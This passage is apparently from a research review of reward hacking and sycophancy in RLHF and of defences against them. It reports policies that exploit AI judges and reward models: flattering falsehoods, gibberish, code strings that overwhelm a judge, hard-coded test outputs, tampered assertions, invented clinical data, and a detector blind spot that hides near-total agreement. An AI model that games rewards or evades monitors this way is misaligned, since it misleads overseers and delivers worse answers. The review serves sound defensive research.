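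A larger β weakens the amplification but never reverses it, because training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(score gap / β), which is greater than 1 whenever the gap is positive. In the earlier example, raising β from 0.1 to 1 lowers the final rate of agreement from 96% to 39%. Keeping it to 31%, just above the original 30%, would take a β of about 8.6, and at that setting the policy would learn very little. An improvement that 90% of raters prefer, and that the starting model makes 30% of the time, would rise to only 36%, compared with 79% at β = 1.

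Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the penalty can also fail against reward-model errors when those errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x.

For example, suppose that the probability of an error above x is 1/x². One response in a million then has an error above 1,000. A policy that gives such responses 1% of the time gains at least 10 in average reward, at a KL divergence of about 0.08. Rarer, larger errors allow the same gain at a lower divergence. Errors above a million have a probability of 10⁻¹², and a policy that gives those responses once in 100,000 times also gains at least 10, at a divergence of about 0.00015. The policy's other responses are unchanged, so its average true value has hardly changed. If the probability of an error above x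 were e⁻ˣ instead, each of these policies would have a divergence of about 10, so using larger errors would not reduce the divergence.

A policy that repeats this step can earn unlimited reward with almost no KL divergence and no gain in true value. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart". But they also proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then reducing β raises true value without limit.

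Real reward models seem to fall into the safer, light-tailed case. Kwa and colleagues scored 16,000 responses from Llama-7B-chat with Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, and the scores were roughly normally distributed, so light-tailed. They also searched for high-scoring token sequences. A policy that produced the best sequence 1% of the time would gain about 0.02 in average reward at a divergence of more than 13. However, they could search only a tiny part of the possible text, and later attacks on other reward models found much higher scores.

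The condition that errors are independent of true value is more doubtful. Kwa and colleagues think that a dependence between the two explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall under optimization even though reward models appear to be light-tailed. Rater errors clearly depend on true value, since a response may please a user because it leaves out a correction. They are unlikely to be heavy-tailed, because even a response that wins 99% of comparisons leads by only 4.6 in log-odds, so the heavy-tail result applies mainly to reward models. Rater errors get past the KL penalty because a policy can exploit them while diverging little from the base model.

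### More comparisons and larger reward models

More data reduces sampling error, including errors that happen to hide a bias most raters share. Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer an agreeing response to a correction. If ten raters vote, the correction has a 17% chance of winning a majority. With 100 votes the chance is under 2%, and with 1,000 it is practically zero. Even the idealized reward that Shapira and colleagues analyse, learned from unlimited comparisons with unlimited capacity, scores agreement higher if the raters prefer it.

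Larger reward models can copy subtler rater errors. A small one may not be able to tell a convincing invented statistic from a clumsy one. A larger one may learn the difference and, if raters believe the convincing ones, will reward them. The evidence on scale is mixed. Wang and colleagues report that sycophancy in twelve leading language models had separate linguistic and emotional components, each of which increased with the model's capacity. That evidence is indirect because these were not reward models. Shapira and colleagues saw little effect of size among reward models.

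More data and scale should help when sycophancy arises because the reward model itself overgeneralizes. A better reward model could learn which claims the raters wanted a response to agree with.

Learning that distinction may be difficult. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models only on questions where they scored the right answer highest when the user suggested nothing. A simple linear change to the models' internal activations could not make them agree less with users' wrong suggestions without also making them agree less with right ones or doing other damage. The signal for agreement seems to overlap with signals that the reward models need.

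### Fresh ratings of the policy's responses

Repeated relabelling is the most direct of the four defences, because raters judge the responses that the policy has learned to produce. FAR AI, a research organisation, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that a policy trained on a reward model learns, in part, to exploit that model. Fresh human feedback can correct the reward model, but FAR AI warned that the policy may find exploits faster than people can correct them, or may learn to trick the raters.

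A critic replied that the first danger, a fragile reward model, mostly means that more ratings are needed, and that larger models have tended to need fewer. On this view, the reward model only has to be right, on average, about the current policy's responses, rather than withstand every possible attack, and each round of ratings allows the policy to move a little further. The critic also expected any remaining exploits to be fairly harmless, since they would make a product worse in ways that companies have good reason to fix.

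FAR AI's side answered that correcting most exploits one at a time could take people an enormous amount of work. They also worried that if training rewards bad behaviour before the correction arrives, later training might teach the policy to hide the behaviour instead of removing it. One suggested safeguard is to return the policy to an earlier checkpoint after each round of ratings and repeat the training with the corrected reward model, so the policy doesn't keep what it learned from the faulty one.

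Later evidence partly supports each side. Adv-RM's attack stopped working after two rounds of retraining, which suggests that the number of rounds can be manageable. But Tamber and colleagues found that training against one family of attacks often left a model open to another. The two sides disagreed less about the second danger, because the critic accepted that the method requires people who are hard to fool. Wen and colleagues' judges did not meet that condition, since they accepted many more wrong answers after the models were trained.

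If raters are easy to fool, relabelling can even make the policy worse. The table illustrates this with the four responses from the Great Wall example, under the unrealistic assumption that the starting model gives each equally often. It shows the ideal policy at β = 0.1, first with the original scores and then after relabelling has made every score equal to the raters' judgement.

| Response | True value | Share with original scores | Share after relabelling |
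| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest correction | 1.0 | under 0.01% | 4% |
| Flattering falsehood | −0.5 | 0.03% | 84% |
| Nonsense text | −2.0 | 12% | under 0.01% |
| Padded answer | 0.3 | 88% | 11% |

Relabelling has removed the reward-model error completely, but the average true value has fallen from 0.03 to −0.35 because the padded answer had been preventing the flattering falsehood from being chosen. Some other numbers would give a better result, but the method does not guarantee one.

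The choice of responses to relabel also matters. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer trivia questions after the user had stated a wrong answer. The model could give only the user's answer or the correct one, and it chose the wrong one 3.1% of the time. The researchers calculated that ideal training, at a β of 0.25, against an AI judge instructed to reward agreement would raise the error rate to 37.7%.

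Next they replaced the judge's scores with correct ones wherever they had a label. After 256 labels on answers drawn from the starting model, the error rate was still above 33%, because 97% of those answers were right and gave no information about the judge's bias towards wrong ones. Envelope sampling, the researchers' alternative, draws answers from the policy that the flawed judge would produce and gives extra weight to that policy's less likely answers. Half of the answers labelled this way were wrong, and 256 labels reduced the error rate to 2.1%.

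A more realistic experiment on clinical notes gave a similar result. The AI judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the policy to invent patients' vital signs. Another AI model revised the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes. After training, 19.8% of the policy's notes contained three or more invented vital signs when the eight notes came from the starting model, compared with 1.0% when they came from the envelope. A stronger AI model, rather than physicians, labelled the eight notes.

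The trivia result used the true answers as labels, so it doesn't show that a defence against reward-model errors can cure sycophancy that comes from raters. If the labels had come from raters who prefer the user's answer 60% of the time, perfect relabelling at the same β would raise the model's error rate on a question from 3.1% to 14%. Envelope sampling is good at finding responses on which the judge and the labeller disagree, but it can't find the labeller's errors.

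### When these defences do reduce rater errors

The second premise assumes that all raters share one bias, but real raters differ. The three datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared differed widely in how strongly raters favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, although differences in prompts and responses may explain part of this. Reward models trained separately on the three datasets would probably disagree about answers that agree with such claims.

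Suppose three groups of raters overrate an agreeable answer by 0.9, 0.4 and −0.1. If developers pool the ratings, every reward model learns a bias of about 0.4, and the ensemble shows no disagreement. If they train one reward model per group, the mean bias is still 0.4, but the standard deviation across the models is also about 0.4. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean removes almost the whole bias. Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the random seeds and trained every model on the same comparisons, so their results provide little evidence on whether training one model per group would work.

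Disagreement between groups of raters doesn't show which group is right, so the same subtraction would also penalize a good answer that only one group knew enough to appreciate. And it would do nothing about mistakes that every group makes, such as missing a subtle flaw in a program after inspecting it for ten minutes.

Limits on optimization are the other exception, because they reduce both kinds of error to some extent. A KL penalty, a smaller N in best-of-N and stopping training early all reduce how much a rater bias is amplified, but they also reduce how much the model learns from correct ratings. These limits protect most when the starting model rarely agrees with false beliefs, so the same penalty works better if developers first train the model to correct users.

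However, a policy tends to learn to exploit rater errors earlier in training. Flattery, for example, is usually close to what the starting model already writes, so a policy can learn it early and with little change, while the most extreme reward-model errors are much further from the starting model's writing. In the earlier example of length bias, stopping at 300 words would have avoided all of the reward-model error and none of the rater error.

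## Whether defences against rater errors also protect the reward model

Defences against rater errors add information about true value, which ensembles and KL penalties lack. Developers can decide to penalize endorsing a false belief, write principles for an AI to apply, or give raters better ways to find mistakes. The main objection is that many of these defences rely on another trained model, such as an agreement detector, a critic or an AI judge. A policy might learn to exploit that model's errors as it exploits a reward model's, and the defence would then replace a rater error with something very like a reward-model error.

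### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues looked for the smallest change to training that stops agreement with false beliefs from becoming more common. Their solution subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that endorses a user's false belief. Ideal training then multiplies the odds of agreement by

(m₁ / m₀) × exp(−λ/β),

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of exp(reward/β) among agreeing and correcting responses. The odds stay where they started if this equals 1, which requires

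λ = β × ln(m₁ / m₀).

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already makes agreement rarer and the penalty is zero.

If there is one agreeing response and one correcting response, and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing one, then m₁/m₀ is exp(0.41/β). The β cancels in the penalty β log(m₁/m₀), so a penalty of about 0.41 is right at any strength of optimization. This penalty removes the score gap between the two responses. At β = 0.1, the policy then agrees 30% of the time, as it did before optimization, instead of the 96% it would reach without the penalty.

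When the agreeing responses differ in score, the penalty needed depends on β. In the earlier example with one fawning response in ten, the agreeing responses scored slightly lower on average than the correction, so a developer who looked only at averages would set no penalty. The formula gives a penalty of 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.39 at β = 0.1, because optimization is stronger at lower β and concentrates on the agreeing responses that score best.

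Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that agree with false beliefs no more often than the starting model, the policy trained with this penalty is closest in KL divergence to the one ordinary training would have produced. The penalty is the same for every agreeing response, so the policy can still learn from the ratings which corrections are clearer. But the method only prevents agreement from increasing, so a model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training will still do so afterwards.

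A separate penalty for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalise to new prompts, so they also derive a single penalty that keeps the average rate of agreement constant. The rate can still change a lot on particular kinds of prompt. Suppose that two kinds of prompt are equally common, the starting model agrees 30% of the time on both, and agreement scores 0.2 higher than disagreement on the first kind and 0.6 higher on the second. At β = 0.1, a penalty of about 0.485 keeps the average at 30%, but agreement falls to 2% on the first kind and rises to 58% on the second.

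To apply the penalty, developers need to know that the response agrees with the user and that the user is wrong. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty in training, but other researchers have tried similar corrections.

### Probes that look for agreement

Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, trained a probe on a reward model's internal activations to estimate how sycophantic a response was, and subtracted a multiple of this estimate from the reward. They tested the corrected reward on feedback about 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. As N grew in best-of-N sampling, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion with the original reward, but less with the corrected one.

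N was at most 32, which limits the KL divergence to about 2.5, and the candidates came from a model that had not been trained against the probe. The probe evidently works on ordinary text, but the experiment didn't test how well it would work after a policy had learned phrasing that the probe misreads.

*One Bias After Another* tests a related correction, which deletes a direction from the reward model's activations instead of subtracting a score. Before the correction, hedging the right answer with "I'm not entirely sure" lowered the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Afterwards, the average loss was close to zero. The method also reduced biases about length and an answer's position in a list. Applying all these corrections together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

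Agreement with the user was much harder to correct. On one set of questions, the correction made Skywork's 8-billion-parameter Qwen reward model accept a user's wrong suggestions less often (16.0%, down from 36.5%). But the model also accepted right suggestions less often (16.8%, down from 57.0%) on questions it would otherwise have got wrong. On school arithmetic, the correction made a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI accept wrong suggestions more often (89%, up from 76%) and right ones far less often (28%, down from 96%).

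The reason seems to be that the activations show much more clearly whether a response agrees with the user than whether the user is right. A linear classifier could separate long answers from short ones almost perfectly in most of the reward models, but it scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance, at separating agreement with right suggestions from agreement with wrong ones. Developers who want to penalize only agreement with false claims therefore need another source for the facts, such as training prompts written around beliefs they know to be false.

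Probes did work against at least one probable reward-model error. Developers had curated the training data of several recent reward models to remove a preference for long answers, and the models ended up penalising long answers that were correct. This error probably came from the reward models, since few raters would endorse choosing a wrong answer because the right one was wordy. The Allen Institute's model preferred a correct arithmetic solution to an incorrect one 81% of the time when the correct one was concise, but 56% of the time when it was wordy. Deleting the length direction raised the 56% to 76%.

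### Changing who rates

Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because they like to see the user supported, or because they share the user's belief and choose the answer that matches it. Shapira and colleagues argue that if the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, and independent raters should reduce it.

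Suppose people who hold a misconception choose an answer that agrees with it over one that corrects it 90% of the time, and everyone else does so 30% of the time. Users who rate answers to their own mistaken questions will choose the agreeing answer 90% of the time. Independent raters, a fifth of whom share the misconception, will choose it 42% of the time, so most of their ratings will favour the correction. If more than a third of them share it, most ratings will again favour the agreeing answer.

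This is still a conjecture. Sharma and colleagues' crowdworkers chose more sycophantic answers when the misconceptions were hard to recognise, even though they were independent. Independent labelling adds no trained model, so the objection about trained models does not apply to it, but it does not correct the reward model's own errors.

Another option is to write down principles for a good response and have an AI apply them. Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for this approach, because explicit rules need not contain the raters' biases. But the AI that applies the rules may have its own biases. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) had three open models rank responses according to the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, which explicitly discourages sycophancy. Each model also graded the responses on 89 criteria drawn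 from the constitution, and the researchers calculated which weights on the criteria best reproduced its rankings. For Gemma 3 12B, the weight on sycophancy was positive, so sycophancy raised a response's predicted rank. The weight was near zero for Qwen3 14B and negative for GPT-OSS 20B.

This preference would have been hidden in an ordinary reward model, but Gaebler and colleagues could see its weight and change it. Their grader measured sycophancy by comparing each response with new responses to the same prompt without the user's opinion, so agreement the model would have expressed anyway did not count. Penalizing sycophancy made all three trained models much less likely to rate a text higher because the user liked it. This also held for arguments, a type of text left out of training. Some of this bias remained, partly because the grader made mistakes and a strong penalty can favour a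 sycophantic response that the grader misjudged.

Gaebler and colleagues also planted gender stereotypes in preference labels for job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes, while those trained with the criteria-based reward mostly did not. One criterion recorded whether a response treated men and women differently, but none recorded which gender it favoured, so the reward could hardly represent the stereotype.

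The same restriction should give some protection against reward-model error. A weighted sum of 89 grades can't give gibberish a high score unless the grader gives it high marks on particular criteria, so the weak point is the grader. Gaebler and colleagues only chose the best response from fixed sets of candidates and fine-tuned on the chosen responses. They leave open whether reinforcement learning would lead to reward hacking.

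### Helping raters find mistakes

To avoid errors of competence, raters need more time, better tools or someone to point out the faults. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a study mostly from Google DeepMind, tested tools on 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses to users. Raters with web search judged whether each sentence was accurate. They checked about 25 sentences an hour and were right 75.1% of the time, or 80.6% when the researchers took the majority verdict. An AI fact-checker with a search engine was right 87.7% of the time.

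The AI fact-checker judged each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of those verdicts that agreed. On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, people were right more often than the AI (71.3% against 60.5%). Leaving those sentences to people and the rest to the AI gave an overall accuracy of 89.3%.

The researchers then gave the raters help from the AI on these difficult sentences. Showing them only the search results and quoted evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%. Also showing them the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence made them rely on the AI too much. As raters gained practice, the evidence stopped helping and the more leading kinds of help made them less accurate.

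AI-written critiques carry the same risk. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, which could remove the benefit of involving a person. According to Jain and colleagues, an earlier AI critic called CriticGPT outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

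In a debate, two AIs argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) compares debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for a randomly chosen answer that has a 50% chance of being right. People with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate did better than consultancy in both groups, so it may help raters who begin with a misconception, whereas independent labelling is meant to replace them.

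Debate may not help when the judge is a weaker AI model. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report that debate helped human judges but not weaker models. A developer who used a weaker model as the judge to save money could therefore lose the benefit.

In all these experiments with tools and debate, people judged whether a claim was true, so the experiments did not test errors of preference. Knowing the facts is sometimes enough to correct a rating. In the Great Wall example, raters who learn the truth put the flattering falsehood (0.1) below the honest correction (0.6), even though they still like its tone. But suppose two responses to a mediocre poem are equally accurate about its metre, and one also calls the poet gifted. A fact-checker has nothing to correct, and if 60% of raters enjoy the praise, the score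 gap of 0.41 remains. A critic could object that the praise is undeserved, but the raters may already know that.

### When the added model becomes the target

The objection about trained models is strongest when the model's output is part of the reward. An agreement detector or an AI judge scores every response during training, so the policy is optimized directly against its mistakes. A fact-checker that only assists raters affects the policy through the labels, so the policy can exploit its mistakes only as far as the reward model has learned them. This protection depends on raters using their own judgement. If they just accept the fact-checker's verdict, they will also endorse any response that fools it, and its error becomes a rater error.

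Shapira and colleagues warn that optimizing against the detector behind their own penalty may exploit its systematic errors. Any practical detector is noisy because users often imply their beliefs, and a response can endorse a belief through selective framing without saying so.

A small blind spot in the detector is enough to undermine the penalty. Suppose that, in the two-response example with a penalty of 0.41, the detector misses one in 100 agreeing responses because of their wording. These missed responses make up 0.3% of the starting model's output and escape the penalty.

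| β | Agreement the detector finds | Actual agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 29.7% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 3% | 94% |

At β = 0.05 the detector finds almost no agreement, although the policy now agrees with nearly every false belief. A developer who used the same detector to check the result would conclude that the penalty had worked very well.

Real policies find only some blind spots. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in an AI judge to study this. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on rubric scores plus a bonus of 0.5 for any response that had a chosen feature. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. They tested each feature on two datasets, VerInstruct for following instructions and HealthBench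 for medical questions.

| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Exploitation began at step | Odds ratio with good answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 68 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | never | – |
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
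| VerInstruct | Blessings | never | – |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and in poor answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. A value above 1 means it was more common in good answers. Within each dataset, the higher a feature's odds ratio, the sooner the policy exploited it. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training on the honest part of the reward also made features associated with good answers more common. They suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the policy to discover in time, much as Lyu and colleagues found with trick phrases.

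By this reasoning, a judge's bias towards agreement would be easy to find. Starting models already agree with users fairly often, and since many users are right, agreement often accompanies a good answer.

Exploiting the self-praise bonus lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training without a planted bias raised it to 47.4. An AI agent that read the training logs, without seeing the planted bonus, identified when exploitation began in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. But a separate bonus of 0.5 for one feature is a larger and cleaner bias than most judges are likely to have, so the six successes out of eight are weak evidence of how often policies exploit ordinary judges.

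Policies also exploit judges when nothing has been planted, as the trivial phrases that fooled AI judges showed. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes a training run in which an AI judge checked the single action that a search task required. The agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex strings of code, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. The developers stopped this by adding a general check on style. Explicit penalties can also shift a policy from one bias to another. In *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), for example, a length penalty made the policy's answers shorter but overconfident.

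### Better ratings of the policy's own responses

Some defences against rater errors can also correct the reward model, if developers use them to rate what the policy now produces. This is the best reply to the objection. The Great Wall example shows why it matters both to use such a defence and to apply it to the policy's current responses. The table gives the ideal policy at β = 0.1, again assuming that the starting model gives each of the four responses equally often. "Informed" raters have learned the truth about the wall, so they lower their rating of the flattering falsehood to 0.1 and leave their other ratings unchanged.

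| What the developers do | Flattering falsehood | Nonsense text | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep the original scores | 0.03% | 12% | 0.03 |
| Inform the raters, but leave the reward model's errors in place | under 0.01% | 12% | 0.03 |
| Relabel with uninformed raters | 84% | under 0.01% | −0.35 |
| Relabel with uninformed raters and add the agreement penalty | 25% | under 0.01% | 0.24 |
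| Relabel with informed raters | 0.2% | under 0.01% | 0.49 |

Informing the raters does almost nothing by itself, because the reward model still overrates the padded answer and the nonsense. The agreement penalty would not help with the original scores either, because the policy already gives the falsehood much less often than the starting model does, so the formula sets the penalty to zero. Once relabelling has removed the reward-model errors, the penalty needed is 0.28 and it makes a large difference. Relabelling with informed raters works even better, although the policy then gives the padded answer 73% of the time because the raters still like it.

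Judges that check carefully are also harder to exploit than judges that rely on impressions. A judge that checks facts, for example, has none to verify in a response consisting only of "Solution". *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* provides some evidence from medical questions. Before training, a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, wrongly credited 10.3% of the rubric's criteria, compared with 4.8% for a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Training widened the difference. Of the criteria that the weak judge newly credited at each check, the share that all three reference judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the stronger judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

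On HealthBench, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving until the end of training. Both judges made the same types of mistake, but the weak one made about seven times as many.

Even the stronger judge could not make up for omissions in the rubric. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of errors in automatic graders, reports that judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Jain and colleagues measured their fact-checker's 87.7% accuracy on ordinary Gemini responses, and no one has shown that a fact-checker like theirs would stay that accurate against a policy trained to get false sentences past it.

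The same survey describes an experiment with judges that either gave a verdict directly or reasoned first. Policies exploited the judges that did not reason, whatever their size. Policies trained with reasoning judges also scored well with the "gold" judge, the stronger model that stood in for true quality, but they did so by fooling it. One of them reached a win rate of 89.6% on a creative-writing benchmark. If we treat the gold judge as the rater, the reasoning judges reduced the reward-model error, but the policies learned to exploit the rater instead.

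## Defences tested on several kinds of reward hacking

Most experiments try one defence against one kind of reward hacking, so conclusions about whether a defence that works against one kind also works against another have rested mainly on argument. A few recent studies test the same defence on several kinds. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison. Its method trains a language model to exploit a reward model, and trains a classifier to recognise the exploits. During training of the real policy, the method lowers the reward for responses that the classifier flags as suspicious.

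### How Adversarial Reward Auditing works

The reward model stays fixed throughout. The model that looks for exploits, which Beigi and colleagues call the Hacker, begins as a copy of the starting model. Reinforcement learning trains it on the reward

reward-model score + 0.5 × ln a,

where a is the classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the response is genuine. When a is close to 1, the second term costs almost nothing. At a = 0.1 it costs 1.15. The Hacker therefore earns most from responses that score highly and also get past the classifier. A KL penalty keeps its text close to normal language.

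The classifier, or Auditor, is a small neural network with 25 to 50 million parameters. Its input is the reward model's internal activations, taken just before the last layer turns them into a score, rather than the text of the response. Two responses can get the same score for different reasons, and the activations contain some information about those reasons that the score does not.

The Auditor has to learn from examples of both kinds. The genuine ones are responses that raters preferred, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against a ground-truth measure for each task. The exploits come from the Hacker, but some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are simply good. To pick out the suspicious ones, the researchers calculate

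(1 − C) × G.

G measures how far the Hacker's response outscores the response that raters preferred, as a multiple of the score gap between the preferred and rejected responses. It is zero if the Hacker's response scores no higher than the preferred one. C compares two directions in activation space, one from the rejected response to the preferred one and one from the rejected response to the Hacker's. It equals 1 if the directions match and 0 if they are perpendicular. The Hacker's response is suspicious if it outscores the preferred response but differs from the rejected one in a different way than the preferred response does.

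The Hacker and the Auditor train in turns. A store of past exploits that the Auditor had missed keeps it from forgetting them when the Hacker moves on to something else. Once this contest is over, the researchers freeze the Auditor and train a new policy on

reward-model score × a^γ.

They set γ to 2 for sycophancy and length and to 3 for coding. With γ = 2, a response with a = 0.9 keeps 81% of its score and one with a = 0.2 keeps 4%. In a test on high-scoring responses, the genuine ones kept about 80% of their reward and the exploits kept 5% to 7%.

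This multiplication makes sense only if scores are positive, because shrinking a negative score raises it. The zero point also matters, because adding 100 to every score would make the Auditor's verdict far more important than the differences between scores.

The activations do seem to contain useful information. Beigi and colleagues took 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits, all with high scores. The reward model gave the genuine responses an average score of 0.91 and the exploits 0.89, so it barely distinguished them. The Auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21, and GPT-4's, based on the text alone, were 0.78 and 0.34.

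### How much sycophancy each defence removed

Beigi and colleagues tested defences against three kinds of reward hacking. For sycophancy, they trained the reward model on HH-RLHF and measured how often the policy gave up a correct answer when the user disagreed. For length, they counted tokens. For coding, they measured how often the policy hard-coded the expected outputs or tampered with the tests' assertions. The table gives the sycophancy results for Llama-3.1-8B. Training without a defence raised the sycophancy rate by 33.5 percentage points, and the third column shows how much of that rise each defence removed.

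| Training | Sycophancy rate | Share of the rise removed | Helpfulness | Helpfulness lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | – | 44.8 | – |
| No defence | 67.6% | 0% | 79.2 | 0 |
| KL penalty | 53.8% | 41% | 70.1 | 9.1 |
| Ensemble | 49.8% | 53% | 66.9 | 12.3 |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 60% | 72.8 | 6.4 |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 73% | 70.4 | 8.8 |
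| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 93% | 78.6 | 0.6 |

The defences ranked in the same order against the other two kinds of hacking. Auditing removed 92% of the increase in length and 73% of the increase in code gaming. Adv-RM, which retrains a reward model on responses that a second one rejects, removed 72% and 39% respectively. The ensemble removed 61% and 31%, and the KL penalty removed 40% and 25%. Results for Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B were similar.

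The ensemble removed half of the rise in sycophancy, which is surprising because averaging reward models can't remove a bias that they all learned from the same raters. Weaker optimization may explain part of this reduction, since the ensemble's policy also lost about a third of the gain in helpfulness.

Another possible reason is that much of this sycophancy came from reward-model error. The reward models may have overgeneralized from cases where HH-RLHF's raters rightly preferred agreement, and reward models trained separately might overgeneralize to different degrees. Beigi and colleagues did not ask raters whether they would endorse the sycophantic answers, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the sycophancy was rater error.

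The comparison with the retrained reward model is also hard to interpret. Both methods used the Hacker's responses, but auditing removed 20 percentage points more of the rise. Beigi and colleagues attribute this to retraining being a one-time fix that the policy can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every response. But both the retrained reward model and the Auditor are frozen during training, and both evaluate every response. The difference might come from the checked examples that the Auditor learned from, or from how it scales the reward.

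### Which audits carry over

Beigi and colleagues also trained an Auditor on one kind of hacking and used it against the others. These figures appear to be for Llama-2-7B. The percentages in brackets are the share of the rise seen in undefended training that each Auditor removed.

| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy rate | Length in tokens | Code gaming rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No Auditor | 72.4% | 347 | 61.3% |
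| Sycophancy | 38.4% (94%) | 178 (85%) | 48.2% (23%) |
| Length | 42.1% (84%) | 162 (93%) | 51.6% (17%) |
| Code gaming | 54.8% (49%) | 246 (51%) | 19.6% (73%) |
| All three | 39.2% (92%) | 165 (91%) | 21.4% (70%) |

Defences against sycophancy worked almost as well against excessive length, and vice versa. Beigi and colleagues describe the transfer to and from coding, where the reduction was about half, as weaker but still meaningful. But an Auditor that can barely tell exploits from genuine responses can achieve as much. In a separate test with Llama-3.1-8B, they trained an Auditor on randomly chosen negative examples. Its average AUC (the chance that it ranks a genuine response above an exploit) was 0.58, where 0.5 is random guessing, yet it removed 55% of the rise in sycophancy, 52% of the rise in length and 33% of the rise in code gaming.

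A poor Auditor probably helps because it weakens optimization. If a is always about 0.5, multiplying the score by a² cuts every score gap to about a quarter, which has the same effect as making β four times as large. The AUC for transfer to and from coding was 0.55 to 0.62, about the same as for the Auditor with random negatives, and the reductions were no larger. The coding results are therefore weak evidence that an Auditor trained on one kind of hack detected another.

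When the Auditor was transferred between sycophancy and length, its AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, close to its AUC on the kind it had trained on, so the transfer looks real. Wang and colleagues class both padding and sycophancy as exploitation of surface features, and this result gives some support to that grouping, at least in this reward model's activations.

### Flaws in the preference data

The ground-truth check on the genuine examples matters for rater error because it keeps out responses that raters preferred but that fail the check. The Auditor therefore learns something about true value that the raters' comparisons don't contain. Beigi and colleagues tried many ways of choosing the negative examples, some of which needed no ground truth, but they always kept the check on the genuine examples, so their tests don't show how well auditing would work with raters' preferences alone.

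Even with the check, the method may miss flattery that raters like. In the Great Wall example, suppose the raters preferred the flattering falsehood (score 0.8) to the honest correction (0.5). The nonsense text scores 1.4, so G is 0.6/0.3, or 2. If its activations have little in common with the direction the raters preferred, say C = 0.1, its suspicion score is 1.8. If the Hacker instead writes a more flattering version of the falsehood that also scores 1.4, G is again 2, but the response has moved in the direction the raters preferred. With C = 0.9, its suspicion score is only 0.2. The check would keep the original falsehood out of the genuine examples, but the new version probably wouldn't count as an exploit.

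Beigi and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that failures aligned with the local preference direction, or caused by deficiencies in the preference data, may need other remedies. Their claim is therefore about exploits of the reward model, and the sycophancy that auditing removed is best understood as one of these exploits.

The experiments don't cover extreme reward-model errors either. None of the three settings involves nonsense text, and the KL penalty discourages the Hacker from producing any. An Auditor might well recognise nonsense from the reward model's activations, but nobody has tested whether learning to do so would help against flattery.

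### Monitors that penalize hacking

In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) also cover three kinds of hacking. They trained Qwen3-4B in three settings, each with a loophole in the reward. During training, they used a probe or an AI judge to flag hacked responses, then penalized or discarded those responses. In the coding setting, Qwen3-4B could overwrite the function that ran the tests. In the biography setting, it could earn reward by adding false claims.

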